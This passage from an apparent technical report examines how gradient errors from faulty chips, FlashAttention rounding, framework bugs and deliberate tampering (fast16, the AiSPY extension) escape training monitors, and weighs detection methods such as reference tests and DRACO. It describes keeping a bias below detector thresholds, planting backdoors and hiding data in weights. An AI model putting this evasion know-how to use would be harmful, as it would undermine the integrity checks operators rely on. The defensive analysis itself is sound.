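The formula also cannot raise an alarm when the gradient's length does not rise, however much the update changes, because ΔG is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite. A compromised kernel that writes directly to Adam's running average m leaves that step's gradient unchanged, so the detector could flag the altered update only if the gradient's length rose at the same step for another reason.

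When an operator reruns a computation to check an alarm, Altenbernd and colleagues expect a faulty chip to give a different result, since the GPU will probably schedule the work differently. But a tampered kernel could add exactly the same error again, so the two results would agree and the operator would dismiss a correct alarm as false.

Ma and colleagues tried a check that does not depend on spikes. For a matrix product C = AB, software can sum each row of C and compare the results with A multiplied by the row sums of B. If the two differ by more than an allowance for rounding, an error has occurred. The check raised frequent alarms on only one of their 15 faulty machines. Some errors were probably smaller than the allowance, and others may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. The check also slowed the chips, which may have made the faults rarer. In bfloat16, the allowance is no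 longer mathematically valid, and the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. An attacker who knows the allowance could keep a bias below it.

### How far the comparison goes

Faulty chips can produce errors less regularly than tampered code. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they repeated the computation that had exposed a defect, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss spiked in only some runs, and at different steps. Software bugs usually cause failures at the same point, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. A tampered kernel could produce the same error in every run, like a software bug, or act at random to imitate a failing chip.

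Hardware errors do follow some patterns, however. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a datacenter GPU. About half of the corrupted values became zero, and only 1% became infinite or undefined. Many of the rest had several bits flipped at once, and exponent bits flipped least often. The exponent flips in the Berlin experiments are therefore an unusually visible kind of error. Replacing a number with zero always reduces its magnitude, so a defect that keeps hitting the same calculation could add an unintended bias in a fairly constant direction.

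When Tyagi and colleagues simulated chip defects, small errors in the backward pass accumulated in some runs without any spike, and the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. The resulting models did worse on two language tests. This suggests that the errors harmed the models, but reshuffling the training data can also change a model's answers, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation.

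Most of the faults in these studies had no fixed direction, so their errors partly cancel, as gradient noise does. If a chip adds an error of 5% of the gradient's length at every step, as machine 11 did at its worst, then after 2,500 steps the errors add up to about 2.5 times the length of one gradient if their directions are random, and 125 times if they all point the same way.

An attacker who chooses the direction of an error can also make a much smaller error effective. By the earlier calculation, if the noise is as long as the true gradient, a bias of 1% of the noise along one direction is about a ten-millionth of the gradient's length in an eight-billion-parameter model. On 14 of the 15 faulty machines, the worst gradient error was thousands of times larger, and the pretraining loss still looked normal. An attacker's error could therefore be far smaller than the errors these machines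 made, so the normal loss on faulty hardware gives little reassurance about errors in a chosen direction.

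## FlashAttention rounding errors: a small bias present on every device

Rounding errors occur in every training run, and they usually cancel because some numbers round up and others round down. Two studies of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention operation in language models, describe runs in which the errors pointed in the same direction step after step. Nobody had tampered with the code, but every GPU ran the same kernel, so the errors had the same effect as a compromise shared by all the GPUs.

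### Where rounding enters the gradient

In attention, each token gathers information from the tokens before it. The network computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. For a query q, the kernel scores the key kⱼ of each available token j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values vⱼ:

sⱼ = α × (q · kⱼ)

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

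o = Σ pⱼvⱼ

Here α is a constant. Each layer does this in several heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation with their own parameters.

In the backward pass, the kernel receives u, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output o, and computes

gⱼ = pⱼ × (u · vⱼ − δ), where δ = u · o

query gradient = α × Σ gⱼkⱼ.

The number gⱼ is the gradient with respect to score j. The correction term δ is needed because the weights must sum to one, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. If δ is too large by e, every gⱼ is too small by e × pⱼ. The resulting error in the query gradient is −αe times the weighted average of the keys, so it lies along the direction of that average.

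FlashAttention saves memory by not storing the full table of attention weights. In the backward pass, it recomputes the weights block by block and computes δ from the saved output o, so any rounding error in o passes into δ. In both studies, the kernel saved o in bfloat16 (BF16), in which neighboring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart.

### A GPT-2 run that collapsed after several thousand steps

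For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small GPT-2 models, had reported that runs with FlashAttention in BF16 could fail without warning. The loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure with a 12-layer model on four GPUs. They recorded the order of the training batches in a failing run and reused it, so that later runs differed only in their arithmetic. Then they changed one part of the calculation at a time:

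| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence as one block | Loss still exploded |
| FlashAttention in layer 2 only, standard attention elsewhere | Loss still exploded |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only, FlashAttention elsewhere | Stable |
| Calculate δ with an equivalent formula that does not use the saved output | Stable |
| Calculate o in FP32, a 32-bit format, and leave the rest in BF16 | Stable |
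| Calculate o in FP32 for six outlier heads only | Stable |

The fault therefore lay in the rounding of one quantity, in a few heads of one layer.

The rounding was one-sided because of how the kernel calculates the weights. To prevent overflow, it subtracts the largest score from each score before taking exponentials, and it divides by the total only at the end. The token with the largest score therefore has a provisional weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the largest score, the kernel adds their values without scaling them. Almost all the values in the affected positions of the value vectors were negative.

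In Qiu and Yao's worked example, the two large terms add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. The standard rule for ties would round such sums up about half the time and down otherwise. But small contributions from other tokens bring the total to −4.70399, just past the midpoint, so it rounds to −4.71875 and is too negative by 0.015. If the two large terms add up to a number that BF16 can represent, rounding removes only the small contributions. That error has the opposite sign but is much smaller, so on balance the output is too negative.

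The incoming gradient u was also negative in the same positions, so the product was positive and δ tended to be too large. When Qiu and Yao added up the errors in δ from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the collapse, the sum stayed positive.

The error in δ carries over into the gradient of the weight matrix that produces the queries. Each token contributes the error in its δ multiplied by a matrix built from the average key and the token's input. These matrices looked similar across tokens and training steps, so Qiu and Yao approximate them by a single low-rank matrix R, which acts in only a few directions. The error moved the query weights a little further along R at each step, until the weights and activations grew so large that training failed.

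Weight decay can limit this kind of drift, but the run used none. At the run's peak learning rate of 0.001, even a typical decay of 0.1 would have acted on a timescale of about 10,000 steps, which is probably too slow to prevent the collapse.

The fix changes only the number that the kernel subtracts from the scores. If several scores tie for the maximum, the new version subtracts twice the maximum when it is positive and zero when it is negative. All provisional weights are then below 1. In exact arithmetic the output stays the same, because the common factor cancels in the final division. With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps under both AdamW and Muon without collapsing.

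Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on two types of NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. An operator who suspected a faulty chip and repeated the run on another manufacturer's hardware would probably have seen the same failure.

### A model that looked healthy for half its training

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a slower failure in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, using 16 GPUs. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, or about 6,000 steps. Then the length of the gradient rose from about 0.4 to several hundred. The final loss was 1.866, compared with 1.665 in an otherwise identical run that calculated attention in FP32. This difference means that the model gives the correct next token an 18% lower probability on geometric average. No value became undefined, so a check for invalid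 numbers would not have caught the failure.

To locate the error, Chen and colleagues froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated the attention backward pass in FP32 for two of the 24 layers. The forward pass was bit-for-bit identical. The model's median gradient norm fell from 5,354 to 18, so almost the entire gradient had been numerical error.

Part of this error came through δ, as in the GPT-2 run, but the output o was wrong for a different reason. To save an instruction, FlashAttention-3 scales each score and subtracts the maximum in a single rounded operation, so the largest score doesn't come out as exactly zero. Developers had known about this since 2024 but considered it a problem only for extreme inputs. They added a fix to FlashAttention-2, off by default, but none to FlashAttention-3.

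Chen and colleagues repaired the forward pass by subtracting before scaling, and the run stayed stable to the end. But the query gradients were still badly wrong. On inputs recorded from the two affected layers, their median error fell from 773% to 219% of the true gradient's length.

The rest of the error came from rounding the score gradients. In exact arithmetic, the score gradients gⱼ of one query sum to zero. If every key shifts by the same vector c, the query gradient changes by αc × Σgⱼ, which is zero, so the query gradient depends only on the differences between keys. But FlashAttention-3 rounds each gⱼ to BF16 before multiplying it by its key, and the rounded values may no longer sum to zero. Any nonzero sum multiplies the average key and adds a false component to the query gradient.

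The paper illustrates this with four keys: (65536, 0), (65536, 1), (65536, 2) and (65536, 3). The constant α is 1/8, and the score gradients are

1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0.

They sum to zero, so the first entry of the query gradient should be zero. In BF16, however, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1. The other three numbers are exact. The sum is now −3/1024, and the first entry becomes

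1/8 × 65536 × (−3/1024) = −24.

The second entry of the true gradient is about −0.13, so the error is about 190 times as long as the gradient. A more accurate forward pass would not reduce the error, because everything was exact before this rounding.

These keys are extreme, but the two affected layers moved in that direction during training. Their keys became very large, and most queries put nearly all their weight on a single key, which makes the true gradient almost zero. The error also reinforced itself, because wrong gradients raised the attention scores, higher scores came with larger keys, and larger keys magnified the error.

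### Restoring the zero sum

Chen and colleagues propose a correction called GProj, which adds up the rounded score gradients and subtracts the leftover sum from them in proportion to the attention weights. In the example, each key has a weight of 1/4, so each score gradient increases by 3/4096, which brings the sum back to zero and removes the −24. The kernel needs a second pass to correct the key gradients in the same way.

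| Attention calculation | Median query-gradient error | Gradient length first exceeds 10 | Final loss | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | after 29.9 billion tokens | 1.866 | none |
| With repaired forward pass | 219% | never | 1.679 | not reported |
| GProj, including that repair | 0.34% | never | 1.665 | 4.7% |
| FP32, optimized kernel | 0.39% | never | 1.665 | 33% |

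The run with only the forward repair most resembles what an attacker might want. The gradient's length stayed normal, and the final loss of 1.679 was only 0.014 nats too high. Each variant had just one run, but the difference is probably real because GProj and FP32 attention finished with the same loss to three decimals. Without those other runs, an operator would have had no reason to think the loss was poor. Monitoring attention scores would have helped, because by 33.6 billion tokens the typical score in the worst layers was about 40,000 to 50,000, compared with under 10 in the accurate runs.

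The unrepaired run was also hard to recognize before it failed. At 23.1 billion tokens, its gradient had a length of 0.358, compared with 0.359 with FP32 attention, and its loss was 0.011 nats higher. But the error in layer 11's query gradient was already 4.5 times as long as the true gradient.

It is unclear how common the problem is. The model is unusual in that its layers draw on the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does not normalize queries and keys, a common safeguard against large scores. In an ordinary 102-million-parameter model, the error in the full gradient stayed below 1% at the normal learning rate. Switching to another fast kernel might not have helped. On the same recorded inputs, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and PyTorch's fused kernels, which also combine the steps of attention into one program, had errors of about 220%. Only PyTorch's slower, unfused version was accurate.

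Qiu and Yao's fix made matters worse in this model. The attention scores were large and often nearly tied, so subtracting twice the maximum shrank many weights to nearly zero. The loss stalled near 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. Operators therefore have to test any patch for a numerical fault on their own model.

In a further case, *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) reports that attention in FP8, an 8-bit number format, failed in all three runs of a 390-million-parameter model using NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library. Moving the backward pass to BF16 while keeping the forward pass in FP8 removed the failure.

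### Silent bugs in training frameworks

Ordinary programming mistakes in frameworks such as Megatron-LM, which divide a model among accelerators, can also give every worker a wrong gradient. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued and the loss fell. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training.

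One bug affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash when eight GPUs shared the work of each layer. The framework summed a gradient across the GPUs, then mistakenly summed the result again, so the weights that normalize the queries received eight times their correct gradient. Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the updates to those weights may have grown by less than a factor of eight. However, the inflated gradient also counts toward the total gradient norm that determines clipping.

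In another case, AdamW used a learning rate of 0.000005 to update weights stored in BF16. Most updates were too small to change the stored values, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not. The loss looked normal. A third bug transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b when the framework loaded the model. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the stability checks.

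Comparison with a trusted reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. For gradients, Plumbline trains the first few layers of a model for one step in the framework and repeats the step on an ordinary processor in FP32, using the model's published reference code. It then computes the relative error for each group of parameters,

‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the framework's gradient and g_ref the reference's. A group fails if its error is more than four times the normal numerical noise. To measure this noise, Plumbline compares two identical runs of the framework, compares the reference in BF16 with the reference in FP32, and takes the larger difference. The gap between good and bad results was narrow. Steps without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and steps that failed because of one had at least 4.35 times.

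*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, compares a distributed training step with the same step on a single device. It gives both the same weights and data, then compares intermediate results module by module, which also shows where an error begins. To estimate how much difference rounding could cause, it runs the single-device step twice, changing the inputs by about one rounding error the second time. TTrace detected 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine and three new ones, including wrong attention gradients when several GPUs split a long text.

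One of the known bugs made the model look up the wrong word vectors. The loss took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds from a single step. The bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted caused errors about 100 times BF16's rounding error, or tens of percent. These errors were far larger than the tampering an operator would most fear.

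### How small an error can a reference test reveal?

A reference test can find a small bias in far fewer steps than the statistical methods. It compares two calculations on the same data, so gradient noise cancels and rounding errors are the only noise left. Suppose these errors amount to 0.3% of the gradient's length, spread evenly over a billion parameters. A bias of 0.01s in one unknown direction, where s is the gradient noise per parameter, then reaches one standard deviation after about 4,000 compared steps, instead of 450 million with the statistical methods. The test also works when every worker has the same bias. But the estimate assumes that rounding errors are independent and average to zero, and the FlashAttention studies show that this can be false even in untampered code.

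The test inputs matter as much as the precision. Developers usually test attention kernels on random, well-behaved inputs. On 58 artificial test cases, FlashAttention-3's median query-gradient error was 0.26%, compared with 773% on the inputs that Chen and colleagues recorded from the failing run. Inputs from the healthy FP32 run would have helped little, because FlashAttention-3's error in layer 11 was only 13% there, about the same as cuDNN's. An operator would need to record inputs from the run itself and repeat the test as training proceeds. *FoldAttention* (2026) does part of this by comparing a new kernel's gradients with a 64-bit calculation on inputs from a real training run.

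Tolerance checks can also miss large relative errors in small values. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) accepts a value if it differs from an FP32 reference by no more than 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. For one document in the failing run, Chen and colleagues measured a query gradient with a total length of 0.0043, about 100 times the true length of 0.000043, yet every entry would have passed that tolerance. The Blackwell paper also reports relative error, which would have revealed the discrepancy.

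*FLAMIA* (2026) found that small mismatches between the forward and backward passes could destabilize training even when the gradients of one step closely matched the reference. Plumbline's gradient test covers only one step of a few layers, and it cannot find a bug in reference code that the framework also uses. But its reference avoids the framework's GPU kernels, so the test would be useful against a tampered kernel unless that kernel behaved correctly whenever it was tested.

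### Why ordinary monitoring missed the errors

Comparing workers with one another would not have exposed the FlashAttention errors. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the spread of the workers' losses, the spread of their gradient lengths, and the average cosine similarity between their gradients. In tests with eight accelerators, both spreads grew when the workers used different random seeds. But an error that all workers share need not increase either spread. If it adds the same vector to every gradient, it will usually raise the cosine similarity, making the workers appear to agree more.

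Both FlashAttention faults showed up in the loss, one after several thousand steps and the other halfway through the training schedule. They became visible because they kept growing. In the 450-million-parameter model, the error enlarged the keys, which in turn magnified the error. An attacker could avoid this feedback loop by holding the added error at a fixed fraction of the gradient noise. Published accidents are probably also unrepresentative, because researchers tend to investigate runs that fail. The run with the repaired forward pass finished with a normal gradient and a slightly higher loss, and Chen and colleagues discovered it only because they were already looking for the cause of a worse failure.

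## Deliberate tampering with numerical software: fast16 and AiSPY

The FlashAttention errors were accidents, but at least one group of programmers has written code to corrupt calculations on purpose. *fast16*, published in April 2026 by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, describes malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. The malware changed floating-point arithmetic inside otherwise normal programs, as a tampered kernel would in a training run, though it had nothing to do with machine learning.

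### How fast16 altered simulations

Fast16 consists mainly of a program that copies itself between Windows computers and a driver, which runs inside the operating system. When Windows reads a program from disk, the driver checks whether Intel's compiler produced it and compares its code with 101 patterns. It replaces matching code in memory, so the file on disk stays the same. Most replacements only redirect the program, but one is a longer block of floating-point arithmetic that rescales the numbers in three arrays.

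SentinelOne searched a collection of software from the period for these patterns and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA 970, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, which analyzes building structures; and MOHID, which models water flow. Symantec's follow-up, *Fast16* (2026), confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, although some of the patterns may belong to other programs.

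Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a blog analysis from April, worked out the arithmetic of the inserted function but not which physical quantity it changed. Reversemode guessed that the malware made a material look stronger than it was. A later post (Reversemode, 2026) credited Symantec and the nuclear expert David Albright with working out the malware's purpose. The code contained the reference value 19.0, which is about the density of uranium in grams per cubic centimeter, and the malware targeted simulations in which explosives compress uranium, as in a nuclear weapon.

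In LS-DYNA, the malware acts only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the process is well under way. When the uranium's density passes 30 grams per cubic centimeter, the malware starts to lower the calculated pressure. The reduction grows linearly with density and would reach 99% at 60 grams per cubic centimeter. At 33, the calculated pressure is about 90% of the true value. When Symantec tested a simulation that reached this density, the uranium compressed more than it should have.

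SentinelOne described the errors as "small but systematic" before anyone had identified the target. They are systematic because the pressure is always too low, though an error of 10% is not small. Each short time step in these simulations starts from the results of the last, so errors can build up much as a gradient bias does.

However, a simulation has no gradient noise to hide an error. Fast16 instead stayed hidden by leaving most calculations alone. An engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA on a car crash would have got the right answer. Similarly, an operator who tests a tampered kernel on random numbers could get correct results and miss the tampering.

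### Would a second computer have confirmed the wrong answer?

SentinelOne points out that a user could have exposed the tampering by repeating the calculation on a separate system. But fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so a second computer at the same site might have run the same tampered code and produced the same wrong result.

The code supports only part of this account. Fast16 does spread through shared folders, and Symantec found that it copies itself only to computers on the local network. But malware also has to spread to reach the computers that run the simulations, so this behavior does not prove that fast16's developers wanted to defeat cross-checks. Neither company describes two infected computers that produced the same wrong answer.

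Some cross-checks would probably have exposed the tampering. Fast16 does not install itself if it finds any of 18 security products, so a computer with one of them would have stayed clean and could have been used for comparison. Comparing results from two programs might also have revealed the problem, even on infected computers, because the malware lowers the pressure by different amounts in each. Based on Symantec's figures, the pressure at a density of 33 would be about 90% of its true value in LS-DYNA and between 73% and 94% in AUTODYN, depending on the version.

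Symantec also found what it calls anecdotal evidence that users noticed a problem. The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, and a group for an older version seems to have been added after one for a newer version. Perhaps a user saw strange results and went back to the older version, and the attackers then targeted that one too. If so, the user suspected the software update rather than an attack.

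### Author, victim and effect

The code shows that its developers knew the simulation programs and the physics of nuclear weapons in detail. It also contains version markers in the style of 1970s and 1980s Unix systems, which SentinelOne associates with experienced government or military programmers. The best clue to the developers' identity is a list that operators at the US National Security Agency used to recognize other hacking software on a target's computer. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the list in 2017. Its entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the agency knew of fast16 and considered it friendly, but an ally could have written the software instead.

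Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware "probably US in origin" and says it was deployed against Iran. The headline of Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* also places the target "likely in Iran". SentinelOne cites public reports that Iranian researchers used LS-DYNA for work relevant to nuclear weapons. This evidence is circumstantial, and neither SentinelOne nor Symantec identifies a victim from the code.

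The effect is even less certain. Symantec thinks fast16 probably delayed the construction of a weapon, but acknowledges that nobody knows how the users reacted. The code changed single outputs but not related values, so an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent. Neither company describes a corrupted simulation from a real site.

Almost ten years before SentinelOne's report, someone uploaded the driver's carrier program to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products. Only one product flagged it, and with limited confidence.

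### A malicious extension for training software

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty et al., 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on machine learning. AiSPY is a malicious extension to a runtime, the software that carries out a model's operations on a processor or accelerator. In the paper's scenario, a developer installs the extension from a public package repository, hoping to speed up training. While the model trains, the extension reads and changes tensors, the arrays that hold weights, gradients and intermediate results.

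The extension needs only ordinary user permissions, and the attacker need not know the model, data or training settings beforehand. Runtimes accept outside extensions because no single developer can support every kind of accelerator, and they give extensions direct access to memory because copying data would be slow. A digital signature can show who published a package but not how it changes gradients.

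An extension's access depends on the framework. ONNX Runtime gives the broadest access, since an extension can read and write gradients and weights between the backward pass and the optimizer step. PyTorch offers no such overall view, so code has to attach to particular tensors or layers through documented interfaces. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, gives a plugin access only to the inputs of its own operation.

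Rahaman and colleagues first tested their attacks in ordinary scripts, then implemented the main ones in ONNX Runtime and obtained the same results. Most large language-model training runs use PyTorch or JAX, but the findings are still relevant to them because a kernel that performs the optimizer step receives the gradients and the optimizer state as normal inputs in any framework.

### Sabotage with random noise

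In the sabotage test, AiSPY added random noise to the gradients late in training. Rahaman and colleagues tried nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, with three random seeds each. Accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points, and by 1.4 on average. The table shows five of the nine:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 94.6% |
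| CIFAR10 | VGG-16 | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR100 | VGG-16 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.6% | 69.1% |

Rahaman and colleagues argue that a developer would blame such a drop on poor settings or bad luck. For models this small, a few repeated runs would be enough to check. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across clean runs of VGG-16 on CIFAR10, while the attack lowered it by 2.5 points. The argument is stronger for a frontier model, because a developer who can afford only one full run has nothing to compare it with.

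The noise itself should have been easy to see, although Rahaman and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable from normal variation. Their formula appears to scale the noise to the spread of the gradient's values across parameters. If so, the noise was at least ten times as large as this spread in eight of the nine combinations when the attack began. This would have increased the gradient's length at least tenfold, and operators of large runs routinely monitor that length.

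The test also does not measure the effect of a persistent bias, because random noise points in a new direction at every step. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the attack ran for the last 16 passes over the data, or about 6,300 steps. By the growth law, a constant error could be about √6,300, or 80, times smaller than the random noise and still move a weight as far, if the loss did not pull the weight back.

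### A backdoor from one image

The backdoor attack more closely resembles a persistent bias. An accomplice outside the runtime must slip marked images, each with a trigger and a false label, into the training data. The extension detects the mark and increases those images' influence on training, so the same image pushes the model toward the same wrong answer in many batches.

With AiSPY, the victim's own training software uses the marked image to compute the weight change that plants the backdoor. A tampered kernel on its own would have to compute that change itself.

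With a single poisoned image, a visible white square trigger worked on 0.3% of CIFAR10 test images without AiSPY and on 97.2% with it. The success rate rose from 0.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR100 and from 0.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than two percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 97% on all three datasets, which its results do not support. One image is also given as 0.02% of the training data, but CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so the correct figure is 0.002%.

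In another attack, which needed no partner, the extension changed the labels of one group of similar images during the last two passes over the data. The finished models gave the attacker's label to 96% to 100% of test images from that group, and accuracy on other images fell by less than one percentage point.

Rahaman and colleagues also used AiSPY to hide a developer's training settings in the weights of language models with 82 million to seven billion parameters. The extension spread each bit of this data over many weights, using small changes that altered perplexity by at most 0.0024. Someone who knew the secret pattern of these changes could read the data without error in all 57 runs. Without the pattern, the changes look like noise. Similarly, a small gradient bias is far harder to find when the operator does not know its direction.

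### What the scanners and audits missed

Rahaman and colleagues ran a wide range of inspection tools on the extension, the data and the finished models:

| What the tools examined | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program files of the extension | ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat, YARA | Some noted features that harmless programs share; none identified an attack |
| Structure of the exported model | Netron, operation counts | Same 49 operations and same file size as the clean model |
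| Training images | SPECTRE, TED | Missed the single poisoned image |
| Finished image classifiers | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning | Failed to detect or remove a backdoor with a hard-to-see trigger |
| Language models with hidden settings | BAIT | Rated all of them harmless |
| Activation and timing statistics at runtime | Performance counters | No better than guessing |

The malware-scanner result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scanners had no rule that could match the attack. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no public set of scanning rules covers attacks of this kind. A company that knew about AiSPY could write a rule for it, but a new variant might evade that rule.

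The data filters detect clusters of unusual examples, so they missed the single poisoned image. When 2.5% of the CIFAR images carried the visible trigger, the same filters were at least 90% accurate. The tools for finished classifiers were tested on a trigger already designed to evade them, and AiSPY does not help an ordinary trigger escape those tools.

None of these tools recomputed a gradient. Rahaman and colleagues suggest repeating some training steps on an independent system, but they did not test this. They expect operators to have trouble telling tampering from harmless numerical differences. This seems too pessimistic for the attacks in the paper, because noise ten times the size of the gradient or a batch with replayed images would cause differences far larger than rounding errors. The concern applies much more to a small, constant bias.

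An attacker may not need to install a malicious package. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) altered the code of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library in GPU memory while models were running. On a workstation GPU with error correction turned off, this cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A normal loss curve also does not prove that the gradients are clean. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added gradients during fine-tuning without changing the loss reported at the same step, although later losses could drift.

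### The gap between these attacks and a frontier run

All these attacks on machine learning took place in researchers' own experiments. Rahaman and colleagues cite two real incidents as evidence that attackers can reach widely used packages: a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils and a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package for developers of language-model applications. The XZ backdoor was a way into other people's computers, the LiteLLM release stole credentials, and neither altered the arithmetic of a training run.

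None of the experiments added a small, constant bias to the gradients of a language model during pretraining. AiSPY's sabotage and backdoor tests used only image classifiers, such as ResNet-50 with about 23 million parameters. Its tests on larger language models involved fine-tuning or damage to finished weights. It is unknown how a drop of one or two points in image classification would translate to a large language model. The closest evidence for a constant bias shared by all devices still comes from the FlashAttention rounding errors, which were accidental.

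Scale would also make the attack harder, because large runs split the weights and gradients among many accelerators and each copy of the tampered code may process only a fragment. Adding a fixed error to each fragment requires no communication between accelerators, but recognizing particular examples or measuring the whole gradient might. Operators also replace kernels as they optimize their software. Fast16 needed separate patterns for up to ten builds of two simulation programs, and an attacker who tampers with training kernels would have to keep up with software that changes much faster.

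## Repeating the computation on other workers: DRACO and random checks

A datacenter operator can give the same training examples to two workers and compare their gradients, which a federated server can't do without its clients' data. If both workers start from the same weights, they should compute the same gradient, so gradient noise can't hide an error. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy note in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) that work in this area assumes a reliable server that holds all the data.

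The drawback is the extra computation. Some methods repeat every gradient many times, while others repeat perhaps one in a thousand.

### Enough copies to correct every error

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, designed a system that produces exactly the same model as training without an attack. Suppose four workers, one of them corrupt, have to find the sum of four gradients, g₁ to g₄. Each worker computes three of the gradients and sends a single combination of them. The following combinations would work:

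| Worker | Message | Correct value if the gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄ | 20 |
| 2 | −g₁ + g₃ + 2g₄ | 10 |
| 3 | −2g₁ − g₂ + g₄ | 0 |
| 4 | −3g₁ − 2g₂ − g₃ | −10 |

The server can recover the sum from any two correct messages. For example, message 1 − message 2 equals g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄, and so does (message 1 − message 3) / 2. Now suppose worker 4 sends 5 instead of −10. The three pairs without worker 4 all give the correct sum, 10, while the pairs with worker 4 give 5, 2.5 and −5. The server accepts 10 because it is the only answer that more than one pair gives.

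DRACO also has a simpler version, in which the workers in each group compute the same gradients and the server takes their majority vote. Both versions need 2s + 1 copies of each gradient to correct the errors of s corrupt workers. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the exact sum with fewer copies. With only 2s copies, s corrupt workers could report the same wrong value and tie with the s honest ones.

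If 100 of 1,000 workers are corrupt, the operator needs 201 copies of every gradient, so the whole group does the useful work of about five workers.

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 workers with five corrupt, which requires 11 copies of each gradient computation. For ResNet-152, a large image classifier, a step took about 68 seconds, compared with 30 under plain averaging and 254 with a geometric median. Computation rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds, but the overall slowdown was modest because sending gradients took most of the time. In a language-model run, where computation usually takes longer than communication, the slowdown would be much closer to elevenfold. The test also showed that DRACO works when a different set of workers is corrupt at every step. It corrects each step separately, so it keeps no history that such an attack could corrupt.

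Newer schemes need fewer copies if the server computes some gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) needs only s + 1 copies to tolerate s corrupt workers. When two workers disagree about a sum of gradients, the server requests the sum over the first half of the examples from both. Their answers show which half they disagree about, and the server keeps halving until a single example is left. It then computes that example's gradient itself and excludes any worker that was wrong. For a batch of 4,096 examples, this takes 12 rounds of halving. With 100 corrupt workers, the operator needs 101 copies, and the server computes at most 100 single-example gradients per step. Using 110 copies reduces that maximum to ten. Either way, the scheme takes about half as much computation as DRACO, which is still far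 too much for a large run.

*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) avoids the growth in copies by encoding the training data before distributing them. With 100 corrupt workers out of 1,000, the encoded data take up only 2.5 times as much space as the original. But the method requires the gradient to be a product of matrices and vectors, as in linear or logistic regression, so it does not work for deep networks.

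### Fewer copies and a robust average

DRACO's 201 copies guard against the worst case, in which all 100 corrupt workers compute the same gradient. This is extremely unlikely if the operator forms the groups at random. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses small random groups. Each group takes a majority vote, and the server combines the results with a robust rule, such as the median, to handle the few groups in which corrupt workers hold a majority.

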